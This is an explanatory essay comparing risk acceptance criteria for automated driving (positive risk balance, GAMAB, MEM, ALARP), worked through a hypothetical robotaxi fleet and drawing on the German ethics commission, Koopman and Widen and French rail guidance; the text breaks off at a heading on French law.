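# Positive risk balance, GAMAB, MEM and ALARP as acceptance criteria for automated driving, and whether they carry over to frontier AI models

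## What a risk acceptance criterion is and why automated driving needs one

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule or value that sets how much risk may remain when a system goes into use. Engineers can make a train, a chemical plant or a self-driving taxi safer, but they cannot eliminate the risk, so someone has to accept what remains or keep the system out of service. Four criteria recur in the debate about automated driving. Positive risk balance (PRB), which a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, requires less harm than human driving causes. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", comes from French railways and compares a new system with an existing one. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), from rail standards, ties the permitted risk to the rate of deaths from technical causes, such as machines and transport, in the age group where that rate is lowest. ALARP, "as low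 as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law. Developers of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, also have to decide how much risk may remain at release. It is an open question whether any of the four criteria would help them.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards, defines much of the vocabulary. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people are in a dangerous situation, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. For a car approaching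 a pedestrian crossing, that means how often someone is on the crossing, how often the car fails to brake, and how often the pedestrian can jump clear.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers have taken protective measures. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

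"This car is safe" therefore combines a factual claim about how much risk remains with a judgement that society accepts that much risk. Testing cannot supply the judgement. An acceptance criterion puts it into a form that engineers can use. ISO/IEC also expect the accepted level of risk to change. It depends on social values, cost and technical feasibility, so it needs review whenever better technology makes a further reduction affordable.

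Outside engineering, "safe" tends to have a stricter meaning. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise drafters to avoid it as a label, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) finds the same absolute meaning in general and legal dictionaries. It warns that regulators who write rules with zero risk in mind leave manufacturers unsure what the law demands and, in the worst case, keep the technology off the road.

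Car makers express the relative idea as "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that contains no number. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the phrase comes from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics. Under that standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to valid societal moral concepts.

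There is also a dispute about what should count as harm. ISO 26262 covers only physical injury to people. Koopman and Widen think this is too narrow for driverless cars, and they cite San Francisco, where the fire department eventually reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Often the robotaxi stops because it cannot handle the situation and blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. Nolte and colleagues reply that established definitions of risk can already include such losses if harm means damage to things people value, including mobility and legality. The choice of definition affects every acceptance criterion. For example, a fleet that blocks fire engines will pass a criterion that counts only deaths, unless someone can trace a death to the delay.

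### How cars managed without a criterion

Nobody had to write down an acceptable level of residual risk for conventional cars. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the driver's ability served as a stand-in. A driver assistance system was acceptable if the driver could overrule it, or if it stepped in only where no human could have controlled the car anyway. Society had already accepted the risk of licensed people driving, and a system that left them in charge seemed unlikely to raise that risk much.

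The standards developed around this arrangement. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate each hazard partly by how well the driver or other people could still avert the harm (its controllability), then apply measures that the industry trusts to be adequate. Salem and colleagues point out that the standard gives neither the criterion behind those measures nor a figure for the risk reduction they must achieve.

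Regulators could also manage without a criterion. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks vehicles against tests for specific safety features, and it can require a recall when a pattern of crashes or other losses points to a defect. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency has not historically considered whether a vehicle as a whole poses less risk than human driving. In practice, the industry presumes a car is safe once it enters series production and treats problems that emerge later as defects to repair.

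### What changes when the driver goes

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, without a human supervising. On the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering association, such systems begin at Level 3; at Level 2 and below, the driver supervises throughout. The controllability rating that used to stand in for a risk acceptance criterion relies on the driver, so it makes little sense for a car with nobody at the wheel.

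One of Koopman and Widen's cases illustrates what else the driver had been doing. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still struck them. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. As Koopman and Widen acknowledge, human drivers also make mistakes of this kind, but a human driver can at least get out and look.

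Keeping a system within its limits of use raises a similar difficulty. Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Safety engineers have long limited their claims to a set of conditions like this and relied on a human operator, such as a pilot, to stay within them. A driverless car has to do this itself. It must refuse trips that would take it outside the ODD and respond acceptably when fog or a flooded street suddenly forces it out.

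Even inside the ODD, the number of possible situations is unlimited. Nolte and colleagues observe that developers cannot foresee every scenario in open traffic, and that very cautious behaviour sacrifices mobility. For example, a robotaxi that stops whenever it detects a possible obstacle would injure few people but would also carry few passengers. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that automated vehicles will have incidents, and concludes that a developer who wants to be ready for liability claims needs a defensible case that society accepts the residual risk. Such a case, a structured argument with its evidence, is usually called a safety case. The acceptance criterion sits at the top of the safety case because it defines what the argument has to prove.

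A 2022 EU regulation quoted by Salem and colleagues requires the manufacturer of an ADS to define acceptance criteria for the residual risk in the ODD. From these criteria, the manufacturer must derive validation targets, which are measurable test results that serve as evidence. The regulation gives a competently and carefully driven car as a benchmark, but Salem and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had specified the reasonable level of risk for such systems, and that experts did not agree on which measures would achieve it. Manufacturers therefore have to choose a criterion themselves and justify it.

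Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, cite a Norwegian standard that requires acceptance criteria to be in place before the risk analysis begins. Otherwise, the manufacturer would be tempted to run the analysis first and set the limit just above the result.

### An example fleet

An example makes the choice easier to follow, though all its figures are assumed. A city of one million people has 1,000 robotaxis. Each drives 4,000 hours a year at an average of 30 km/h, so the fleet covers 4 million vehicle-hours and 120 million kilometres a year. Human driving in this city causes 5 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, which over the fleet's distance comes to 0.6 deaths a year, or three in five years.

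The fleet's own risk is harder to obtain than the human figure, because before launch there are no accident records to count. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to estimate it, by adding up contributions from all the scenarios that the cars can meet within the ODD:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × consequence of the crash)

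Suppose a robotaxi fleet encounters a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars one million times a year. If a robotaxi hits the pedestrian in one of every ten million such encounters, and one collision in ten is fatal, this scenario adds 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 = 0.01 expected deaths a year to the fleet's total. That total omits any scenario missing from the list, and in open traffic the list is never complete.

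Suppose the total for all scenarios is 0.4 deaths a year. Whether the city should allow the fleet to operate depends on the acceptance criterion, and each of the four criteria requires different information in addition to this total.

### A comparator, a limit or a weighing

PRB and GAMAB need a comparator, a reference system whose risk somebody has already measured. Under PRB the comparator is human driving, and the example fleet's 0.4 deaths against 0.6 for human drivers looks like a pass. Under GAMAB it is a comparable existing system. In the French version that Haugen and Rausand quote, a new guided transport system must offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as any equivalent existing one. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so the new system may be worse in some respects if it makes up for this in others. For the example fleet, the existing system might be the city's human-driven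 taxis or an earlier generation of robotaxis, and the verdict could change with the choice. With a comparator, nobody has to name an acceptable number of deaths, which is an advantage. But any flaw in the comparator carries over to the result, so a fleet passes more easily in a city with dreadful drivers.

MEM sets an absolute limit on the risk that a new technical system may add to a person's life. Haugen and Rausand describe the starting point as the yearly risk of death from sources such as work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries, this risk is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, and a new system must not raise that minimum significantly. MEM does not compare an automated fleet with human drivers, so driving more safely than they do is neither necessary nor sufficient to stay within the limit.

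ALARP combines limits with a weighing of cost against risk. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a lower one requires no further measures. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The figure of 0.4 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the example fleet passes. If a better sensor would bring the figure down to 0.3 at modest cost, the operator has to fit it, however favourable the comparison with human drivers. ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but Haugen and Rausand record a usage that distinguishes them. In that usage, accepting a risk means taking it largely as it stands, whereas tolerating one means putting up with it for the sake of some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. Risks in the middle region of ALARP are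 tolerable in this second sense.

These demands rest on different ideas of what is fair or sensible, which match fairly well with three approaches to risk reduction that Haugen and Rausand list. The "technology" approach assumes that risks people have already accepted, even if only implicitly, will remain acceptable, which is roughly the reasoning behind a comparator. Under the "equality" approach, nobody should bear a risk above a given level, as in MEM. The "utility" approach weighs risk reduction against its cost, as ALARP does. Global Railway Review, a trade journal, likewise distinguishes ALARP, as a socioeconomic method, from MEM, as a limit on the risk to an individual.

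*Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of the European rail standard EN 50126, presents ALARP, GAMAB (under its later name GAME) and MEM together in an annex. The annex is informative rather than binding, and the standard sets no safety targets of its own.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular exposed person is killed. Societal risk is the frequency of events that kill at least a given number of people. Collective risk is the expected total number of deaths per year, which is what the 0.6 and 0.4 in the example measure.

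Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria*, a consultancy paper, uses a hypothetical work site to illustrate the difference between individual and group risk. If each worker has a one-in-ten chance of dying every year, a site with ten workers should expect about one death a year. A site with a hundred workers should expect about ten, though each worker's risk is the same. Group figures measure the total harm to expect, but only individual figures show whether some people bear an unfair share of it.

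In the example city, 0.6 deaths a year spread evenly over a million residents gives each of them an individual risk of 6 in 10 million a year. Actual risk varies with exposure. A bicycle courier who spends all day among the robotaxis might have ten times the average exposure, and so a risk of 6 in a million, while someone who rarely goes out has almost none. Exposure can also vary by neighborhood. Of the 74 San Francisco incidents, 11 took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, which a citywide total would not show.

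Societal risk criteria guard against rare disasters, which an average also hides. Haugen and Rausand quote one from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator: a single accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. An accident with exactly 50 deaths at that frequency would add only 0.01 deaths a year to the expected total, a sixtieth of what human driving causes over the example fleet's distance. The regulator clearly based this limit on the size of the event, not on its contribution to the average.

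In *Risk acceptance*, Haugen and Kristiansen allow a decision to use both individual and societal criteria, but the two are not always enforced equally. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, HSE declines to enforce reductions where the risk is purely societal, and asks companies to take the cheaper measures voluntarily.

Societal risk may not matter for cars, since a single crash seldom kills more than a few people. Even for railways, the International Railway Safety Council's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) rejects the term as unhelpful, because a rail accident would not be expected to injure large numbers of people in the surrounding area, and uses "collective risk" instead. This is less clear for a robotaxi fleet, because many cars may run the same software and rely on the same network. Koopman and Widen report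 mass strandings of robotaxis, one of them attributed to a mobile network overloaded by a concert, and ask what would happen in an earthquake. If a faulty update caused ten fatal crashes across the example city in one afternoon, a societal criterion could count them as ten small accidents or one large one, depending on how it defined an event.

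## Positive risk balance, or less harm than human driving

The German ethics commission that proposed positive risk balance (PRB) published its report in June 2017. Two of the report's twenty rules cover the idea, and the commission left most of the details open. The idea still spread, and according to Koopman and Widen, it is the main criterion that the American robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have used in their public claims about safety.

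### How the commission worked

Transport minister Alexander Dobrindt appointed the commission in 2016 to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other thirteen members included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the ADAC motoring club, the chairman of the consumer federation, and a senior manager from both Daimler and Volkswagen.

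The members first met on 30 September 2016. According to their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), they held five plenary sessions, heard outside experts and took test drives in experimental cars. Five working groups covered unavoidable collisions, data, the interaction between people and machines, ethics beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. None was devoted to the acceptable level of risk, which may explain why the commission wrote so little about it. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet then adopted an action plan to implement the results.

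### What the rules require

Under Rule 2, an automated system may receive a licence only if it "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm" relative to human drivers, which the commission also calls a positive balance of risks. This condition is necessary for a licence but not sufficient. This fits the rule's earlier sentences, which put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations and set the complete prevention of harm as the goal.

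Under rule 3, residual risks that technology cannot avoid are no obstacle to automated driving if the balance is "fundamentally positive". Because this tolerance covers only unavoidable risks, a good overall record would not excuse crashes that an operator knew a cheap software change would prevent, if the operator did not make the change. Rule 5 asks for accident prevention wherever it is practically possible, and rule 11 obliges manufacturers to keep improving systems they have already delivered, where that is possible and reasonable. The commission thus combined the comparison with a continuing duty to reduce risk, similar to ALARP, but most later discussion of PRB leaves out that duty.

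According to rule 6, society may have an ethical duty to introduce more highly automated systems if they can prevent harm that now occurs. But in the same rule, the commission calls a legal obligation to use fully automated vehicles ethically questionable, and it adds in its commentary that better safety alone cannot justify making such systems compulsory. Even if robotaxis became far safer than people, the case for licensing them would not by itself justify banning human drivers.

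When a crash is unavoidable, Rule 9 prohibits choosing between victims by age, sex or other personal features, or offsetting one victim against another. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may still be justifiable.

In a chapter of the commentary on liability, the commission states the criterion more firmly, saying that automated driving must not be deployed unless it is statistically safer than human drivers. The commission then asks how much safer a system has to be before society will accept it, and what methods would give reliable confidence, but it answers neither question.

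A summary that circulated with the minister's announcement, reproduced in iMOVE's *Germany releases report on the ethics of automated and connected driving*, goes further than rule 2. It calls automated driving "an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers". Rule 2 requires less harm than human driving before a system can be licensed, whereas the summary treats fewer accidents as enough to create a duty to introduce it. Suppose human drivers in a city have 300 crashes a year, killing a total of 0.6 people on average, and a robotaxi fleet covering the same distance has 200 crashes, killing 0.7. The summary implies that the city has a duty to introduce the fleet, even though it should not license it under rule 2 because the fleet kills more people.

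The German engineering academy acatech, whose president sat on the commission, published a third version in *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). This version still treats the condition as necessary, but it requires systems to be "consistently" safer and measures this by physical injuries. So within days of the criterion's publication, it could be measured by harm, accidents or injuries.

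### Which driver, and in which car

Suppose a more careful analysis raises the estimate for the example fleet from 0.4 to 0.42 deaths a year. The fleet then appears to be 30% safer than human driving, which causes 0.6 deaths a year. The human figure includes everyone who drives in the city, including drunk, exhausted and 18-year-old drivers.

Suppose that impaired drivers cover 2% of the distance and cause 35% of the deaths. The unimpaired drivers then cause 0.39 deaths over the other 98%, which scales up to about 0.40 over the whole distance. The fleet fails when compared with these unimpaired drivers. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 industry white paper, uses the average driver as its comparator, while current UN and UK rules use a stricter one, the competent and careful driver. The case for using the average is that robotaxis would replace the driving that people actually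 do, including drunk driving. The case against it is that drunk driving is already illegal, so a licensing standard should not give automated vehicles credit for being safer than drunk drivers.

A comparison with human driving also depends on the cars' safety equipment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, compare a new automated vehicle with the average American car, which is about 12 years old and has dated safety equipment. They imagine an automated fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The same cars would be safer with a person driving, but the benefit of the braking hides this. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. The example is hypothetical, but they cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of a driver-supervised automation feature had an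 estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

Manufacturers can sell emergency braking without the automation. A fair comparison would therefore be between a robotaxi and a modern car with a human driver and the same emergency braking, even for a regulator who cares only about how many lives the package saves and not which part saves them.

Robotaxis may also replace trips that nobody would have made by car. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than human driving, so a fleet that attracts bus and train passengers could raise total deaths even if it drives as well as people do. If 40% of the example fleet's distance replaced tram journeys with almost no risk, the driving it displaced would have caused only 0.36 deaths a year, so the fleet's 0.42 would be an increase. Rule 2 does not count this increase because it compares the fleet with human driving.

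### Which roads

Each ADS works only within its ODD, and human driving is much safer in some places than in others. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of highway than on the Turnpike, the safest road. An ADS confined to motorways could have a much lower death rate than the state average and still drive worse than people do on the same motorways.

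Whether a fleet appears safer than human drivers can depend on which country's drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen give roughly one death per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Over the example fleet's distance, the American rate comes to about 1.0 deaths a year and the British rate to about 0.39. At 0.42 deaths a year, the fleet would look more than twice as safe as American drivers but slightly more dangerous than British ones.

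The obvious remedy is to use human crash rates from the fleet's own ODD, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends. Regulators have done this only in part. Nolte and colleagues find that the EU's 2022 regulation and UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, both use human performance as a baseline, but only the EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the ODD.

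Comparing an ADS with human drivers only within the same ODD can still miss some of its safety benefit. For example, if an ADS never exceeds 130 km/h on a German motorway, some people who would otherwise have crashed at 180 km/h will let the system drive and arrive safely. The comparison leaves out these avoided crashes because they would have happened outside the ODD. Including them requires an estimate of who would have driven faster than 130 km/h, and crash statistics rarely contain enough detail for that.

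### Which harm

Rule 2 refers to harm in general. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, people usually state PRB in terms of deaths, though a fuller comparison would also cover major and minor injuries and perhaps property damage.

Deaths are the most important measure, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a difference. Minor crashes provide evidence much sooner, but Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone can yet use less severe crashes to predict fatal ones reliably, partly because one defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that earlier trends would not have predicted. Combining the measures into a single score requires deciding how many injuries count as much as a death. The commission ranked harms to guide how cars are programmed for collisions, with death worse than injury and injury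 worse than property damage, but it did not say how many injuries would outweigh a death.

Counting only at-fault crashes can also hide harm. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The following driver would be legally at fault each time, so a count of the fleet's at-fault crashes would leave these out. They also describe a case based on a real crash report, in which an automated car turned across the path of a speeding vehicle and then stopped in its lane. The company attributed more of the fault to the other driver, but the automated car could have avoided the crash by waiting a few seconds. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes. That seems right for a criterion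 about harm, because passengers can be hurt in a crash whoever is at fault.

### Over what period, and on what evidence

Rule 2 does not specify the period over which to compare deaths. Suppose a new fleet causes 0.9 deaths in its first year, 0.6 in its second, 0.3 in its third and 0.2 in each later year, while human drivers would have caused 0.6 every year. A regulator would have to reject the fleet based on the first year alone, but would accept it based on the first five years, in which it causes 2.2 deaths and human drivers would have caused 3.0.

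Over five years, deployment saves more lives, but the people who die in the first year are not the ones saved later. Koopman and Widen treat this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. They also ask how heavily to discount a benefit that may arrive late or never. The commission did not address this case, but it put individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, which weighs against asking today's pedestrians to bear extra risk so that the software can improve.

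The verb "promises" allows for a forecast, while the later phrase "statistically safer" sounds more like a demand for data. Almost no such data exist before launch, and in early 2024 Koopman and Widen put the robotaxi companies' claimed experience at one to three million miles each, far too few to draw conclusions about deaths. If rule 2 required statistical proof from the road before any licence, no company could get the licence it needed to collect that proof. The rule is best read as accepting a forecast at first, provided that somebody can examine the reasons for believing it.

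Medicines regulators face a similar problem. They also approve products on limited evidence and then watch for side effects that the trials were too small to reveal. Engineers have therefore adapted PrOACT-URL, a procedure for weighing the benefits and risks of drugs in Europe, to automated driving. The manufacturer takes the first six steps:

1. Describe the problem, including the ODD and the crashes that the ADS could affect.
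2. State the objectives: the ADS should perform more safely than a human driver, and the risks it avoids should exceed those it causes.
3. Describe the alternative, which is traffic without the ADS.
4. Estimate the consequences of each option.
5. Weigh the favourable effects against the unfavourable ones.
6. Report the uncertainty at every step.

The authority then considers how much risk it will tolerate and whether its decision fits with earlier and later ones. The adapted version adds monitoring after launch, with the results feeding back into the assessment. It deliberately leaves out the monetary cost of accidents.

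For the quantitative part, the engineers measure safety as the average distance between collisions:

d = m / n

Here m is the distance driven in a year and n is the number of collisions of a given severity. The ADS must achieve a larger d than human drivers. For human drivers on German motorways, the distance between fatal collisions involving passenger cars varied between 591 and 782 million kilometres from one year to another. The proposed remedy is to average several years, then add two standard deviations as a margin and a further safety factor for uncertainty about the design.

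In the example city, human drivers cover 200 million kilometres per death and the automated fleet covers about 286 million. If the human figure has a standard deviation of 30 million kilometres, the target before the further factor is 260 million and the fleet passes. If the standard deviation is 50 million, the target is 300 million and the fleet fails. Poor data on human drivers therefore makes the test harder for the fleet to pass. This is cautious, and it gives manufacturers a reason to pay for better crash statistics.

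Before launch, the estimate for the ADS has to come largely from simulation. Engineers run a model of a human driver and the automated system through the same kinds of traffic, including situations in which automation may create a new danger, such as a car stopping in its lane because the person inside has ignored a request to take over. This comparison lets an outsider partly check the promise in rule 2, but it does not settle the value judgements. In the adapted procedure, a committee inside the company that wants to sell the car may weigh the favourable effects against the unfavourable ones.

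### Who gains and who loses

So far the comparison has concerned totals. Suppose the example fleet's deaths break down as follows:

| Deaths per year | Human driving | Robotaxi fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.20 | 0.30 | +50% |
| Everyone else | 0.40 | 0.12 | −70% |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.42 | −30% |

The fleet passes rule 2 on the total. It protects its passengers very well but is worse than human drivers at noticing pedestrians. The yearly risk of death from this traffic falls from 6 to 4.2 in ten million for a resident who walks and travels by car an average amount. It rises from 2 to 3 in ten million for a neighbour who walks just as much but never travels by car or bicycle.

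The commission came close to this problem in section 1.6 of its commentary, which discusses programming cars to minimise the number of victims in a collision. It thought such programming could be justified if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure", and compared it to vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's expected risk is lower with it. Each person therefore has a reason to agree to it, including the people it later harms.

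The neighbour who only walks has no such reason. Everyone can tell before launch that pedestrians will be worse off, so the argument from vaccination fails for this fleet. However, the remark was about collision software, and applying it to licensing is an interpretation. The phrase "in equal measure" is also too strict if taken literally. Seat belts protect people in cars and do nothing for pedestrians, yet hardly anyone objects to them for that reason. A more workable condition is that no group's risk should rise. Rule 5, under which vehicles should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, supports a condition like this but doesn't quite require it.

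An expert group convened by the European Commission set out its recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). As Koopman and Widen summarise them, no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls, and vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities of risk. Koopman and Widen also quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thinks this may be unacceptable even though it saves a net 900 lives.

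Rejecting the example fleet outright to satisfy the no-increase condition would lead to 0.18 more deaths a year than licensing it, or about two every eleven years. There is also no natural limit to the number of groups, and if analysts divide road users finely enough, by age, district and hour of the day, every new technology will be worse for somebody. The loss of life would be considerably smaller if the city could instead keep the fleet off streets with heavy foot traffic, cap its speed, or delay the licence until the cars detect pedestrians better. The condition is most persuasive when such a remedy exists and when people would recognise the groups as having a complaint.

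### Whether net risk is the right test

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. Besides a fair comparison with human drivers, they want minimal transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, almost no negligent driving, conformity with industry safety standards, a reasonable level of risk for each behaviour, and attention to ethics and equity. Two of their hypothetical cases illustrate why fewer deaths are not enough. In one, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign.

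Koopman and Widen's argument about negligence goes further than their argument about vulnerable groups. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the particular case, so a surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still guilty if she runs a red light and kills someone. Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat the maker of a computer driver more leniently. They expect the public to reject cars that kill through blatant traffic violations, even if the cars' average safety record is good.

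This objection combines a prediction about public reaction with a moral claim. Research by Liu and colleagues offers some support for the prediction. They found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only at about a hundred times as safe. The moral claim is that some ways of causing death are wrong even when total deaths fall. A defender of PRB can accept this claim and still object to the conclusion. If a fleet halves deaths, keeping it off the road because some of the remaining deaths involve negligence means that more people die, many of them through the negligence of human drivers. Courts can compensate the victims and punish the company while the fleet keeps running.

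The commission separated the questions in a similar way. It says a death caused by an automated vehicle is always a wrong, compares it to a death from a faulty airbag, and frees the manufacturer from liability if it did everything reasonable to reduce the risk. Liability is not enough on its own, though, because it applies only after somebody has been hurt, and a company may find it cheaper to pay damages than to fix the software. A regulator who knows that the cars roll through stop signs can require the company to fix the problem before anyone is hurt.

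American regulators already treat PRB and the absence of unreasonable risk as separate matters. Koopman and Widen note that people often assume PRB ensures the absence of unreasonable risk. They cite the recall of a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The recall did not depend on whether the cars had fewer crashes than human drivers overall. In another of their cases, a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked only the front half and drove into the back. A fleet with that fault might still be safer than human drivers on average, but an engineer who found the fault would hardly call the risk reasonable.

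Showing the absence of unreasonable risk does not establish a positive risk balance either. ISO 26262 requires engineers to reduce the risk of each hazard separately, but does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. A system could therefore pass on every hazard and still cause more total harm than a human driver. A manufacturer who has shown one still has to argue for the other. Salem and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Favarò on how the two relate, *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"*.

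### Ten times safer, and nowhere worse

The commission did not say how much safer than human driving automated driving must be. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, a group founded in 2014 by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a specific "Gain and Guard" rule for American regulators in *Safety First, Always*. Gain requires rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least ten times lower than those of human driving, averaged over all the ODDs in which a system may operate and weighted by how much it drives in each. Guard requires that none of these rates rise in any single ODD. A system must meet both conditions before full commercial deployment.

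Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, explains the high figure in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, an article for Streetsblog USA. Human drivers killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023, and Conner compares using them as the benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He wants the minimum to rise eventually to a hundred times safer than human driving. His criticism applies to PRB as a complete standard of safety, and much less to rule 2, where human driving is only the minimum and the goal is no harm. But he does identify a weakness in the German text, which has no mechanism for raising the minimum as the technology improves.

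Under Gain, the example fleet would have to cut its deaths from 0.42 to 0.06 a year. That would also solve the pedestrian problem, because a fleet that kills 0.06 people in total cannot kill more than the 0.2 pedestrians whom human drivers kill. In general, a tenfold reduction protects any group that suffers at least a tenth of the deaths under human driving. A smaller group could still suffer more deaths than under human driving. For example, if human drivers kill 0.01 wheelchair users a year, a fleet could kill 0.05 and still satisfy Gain. Guard might not prevent this, because it applies to operating domains, such as night driving or a set of streets, and does not divide victims by type. The framework partly addresses this by separately requiring vehicles to detect people equally well across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices.

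Andrew Miller contributed to the framework and supports it, but in *Ten Times Safer* (2026), published in his newsletter Changing Lanes, he points out that fatal crashes are too rare to compare within a small domain. Under Guard, a regulator could therefore ban a safe system over one unlucky crash or dismiss a dangerous pattern as chance. Gain also makes this problem worse, because it already prevents an increase in deaths in any domain with at least a tenth of the deaths under human driving. Guard therefore matters for deaths only in the smaller domains, where data are scarcest. Miller proposes judging each domain by more common events, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations, and agreeing in advance on how to divide the domains and how much data each needs.

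He is less worried that a factor of ten is too demanding, because he believes Waymo has already reached it. He cites the company's own data, which show 94% fewer serious-injury crashes (a factor of almost 17) and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (a factor of about 5.6) than human drivers in the same cities, over more than 220 million driverless miles. But Gain covers injuries and crashes as well as deaths, so Waymo would not meet it even if independent analysts confirmed these figures.

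That gives more weight to an objection that Miller takes from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. In 2017 they modelled different launch dates for automated cars and found that deploying them when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers saves more lives over thirty years than waiting for improvements of 75% or 90%. Families for Safe Streets would let less capable systems operate under supervision, with example thresholds of two and four times safer for pilot projects. This reduces the harm from waiting but does not remove it. A fleet four times safer than human drivers would cause 0.15 deaths a year in the example city instead of 0.6. For every additional 1,000 such cars that the rule keeps off the road, human drivers cause 0.45 more deaths a year than the cars would have.

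## GAMAB, or at least as safe as the system replaced

GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon") is an acceptance criterion based on comparing a new system's safety with that of existing systems. A city opening a new metro line, for example, can usually compare its safety with that of metros already running. French regulators now prefer the term "globalement au moins équivalent" ("globally at least equivalent"), abbreviated GAME.

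The principle is only informative in the European rail standard EN 50126, but it is law in France. A 2017 decree applies it to every new guided public transport system, such as a metro or tram line, and every change to an existing one. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, first published guidance on it in 2006. The third version is the *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

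### What "globally" allows

In its simplest form, the comparison has four steps:

1. Choose an existing system that provides a comparable service.
2. Establish its risk from accident records or safety documents.
3. Estimate the new system's risk in the same units, adding up all hazards.
4. Accept the new system if its total is no higher.

Suppose an existing tram line causes 0.20 deaths a year: 0.10 in collisions with pedestrians, 0.05 at its doors and 0.05 in derailments. A new line causes 0.12, 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, or 0.19 in total. It passes GAMAB despite being more dangerous for pedestrians, because the reduction in deaths at the doors is larger than the increase in pedestrian deaths.

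STRMTG limits such offsetting for metros and trams. An operator may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as hitting a pedestrian. STRMTG cites the severity of collective accidents and the media attention they attract. A tram line with 0.06 pedestrian deaths, 0.05 door deaths and 0.08 derailment deaths would therefore fail, although its total is also 0.19.

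The operator also may not count the lives saved when people switch from cars to the tram. STRMTG expects that counting them would make future systems less safe. Rail travel is so much safer than driving that even a badly designed tram line could save lives overall if it attracted enough motorists.

### French law for driverless road transport

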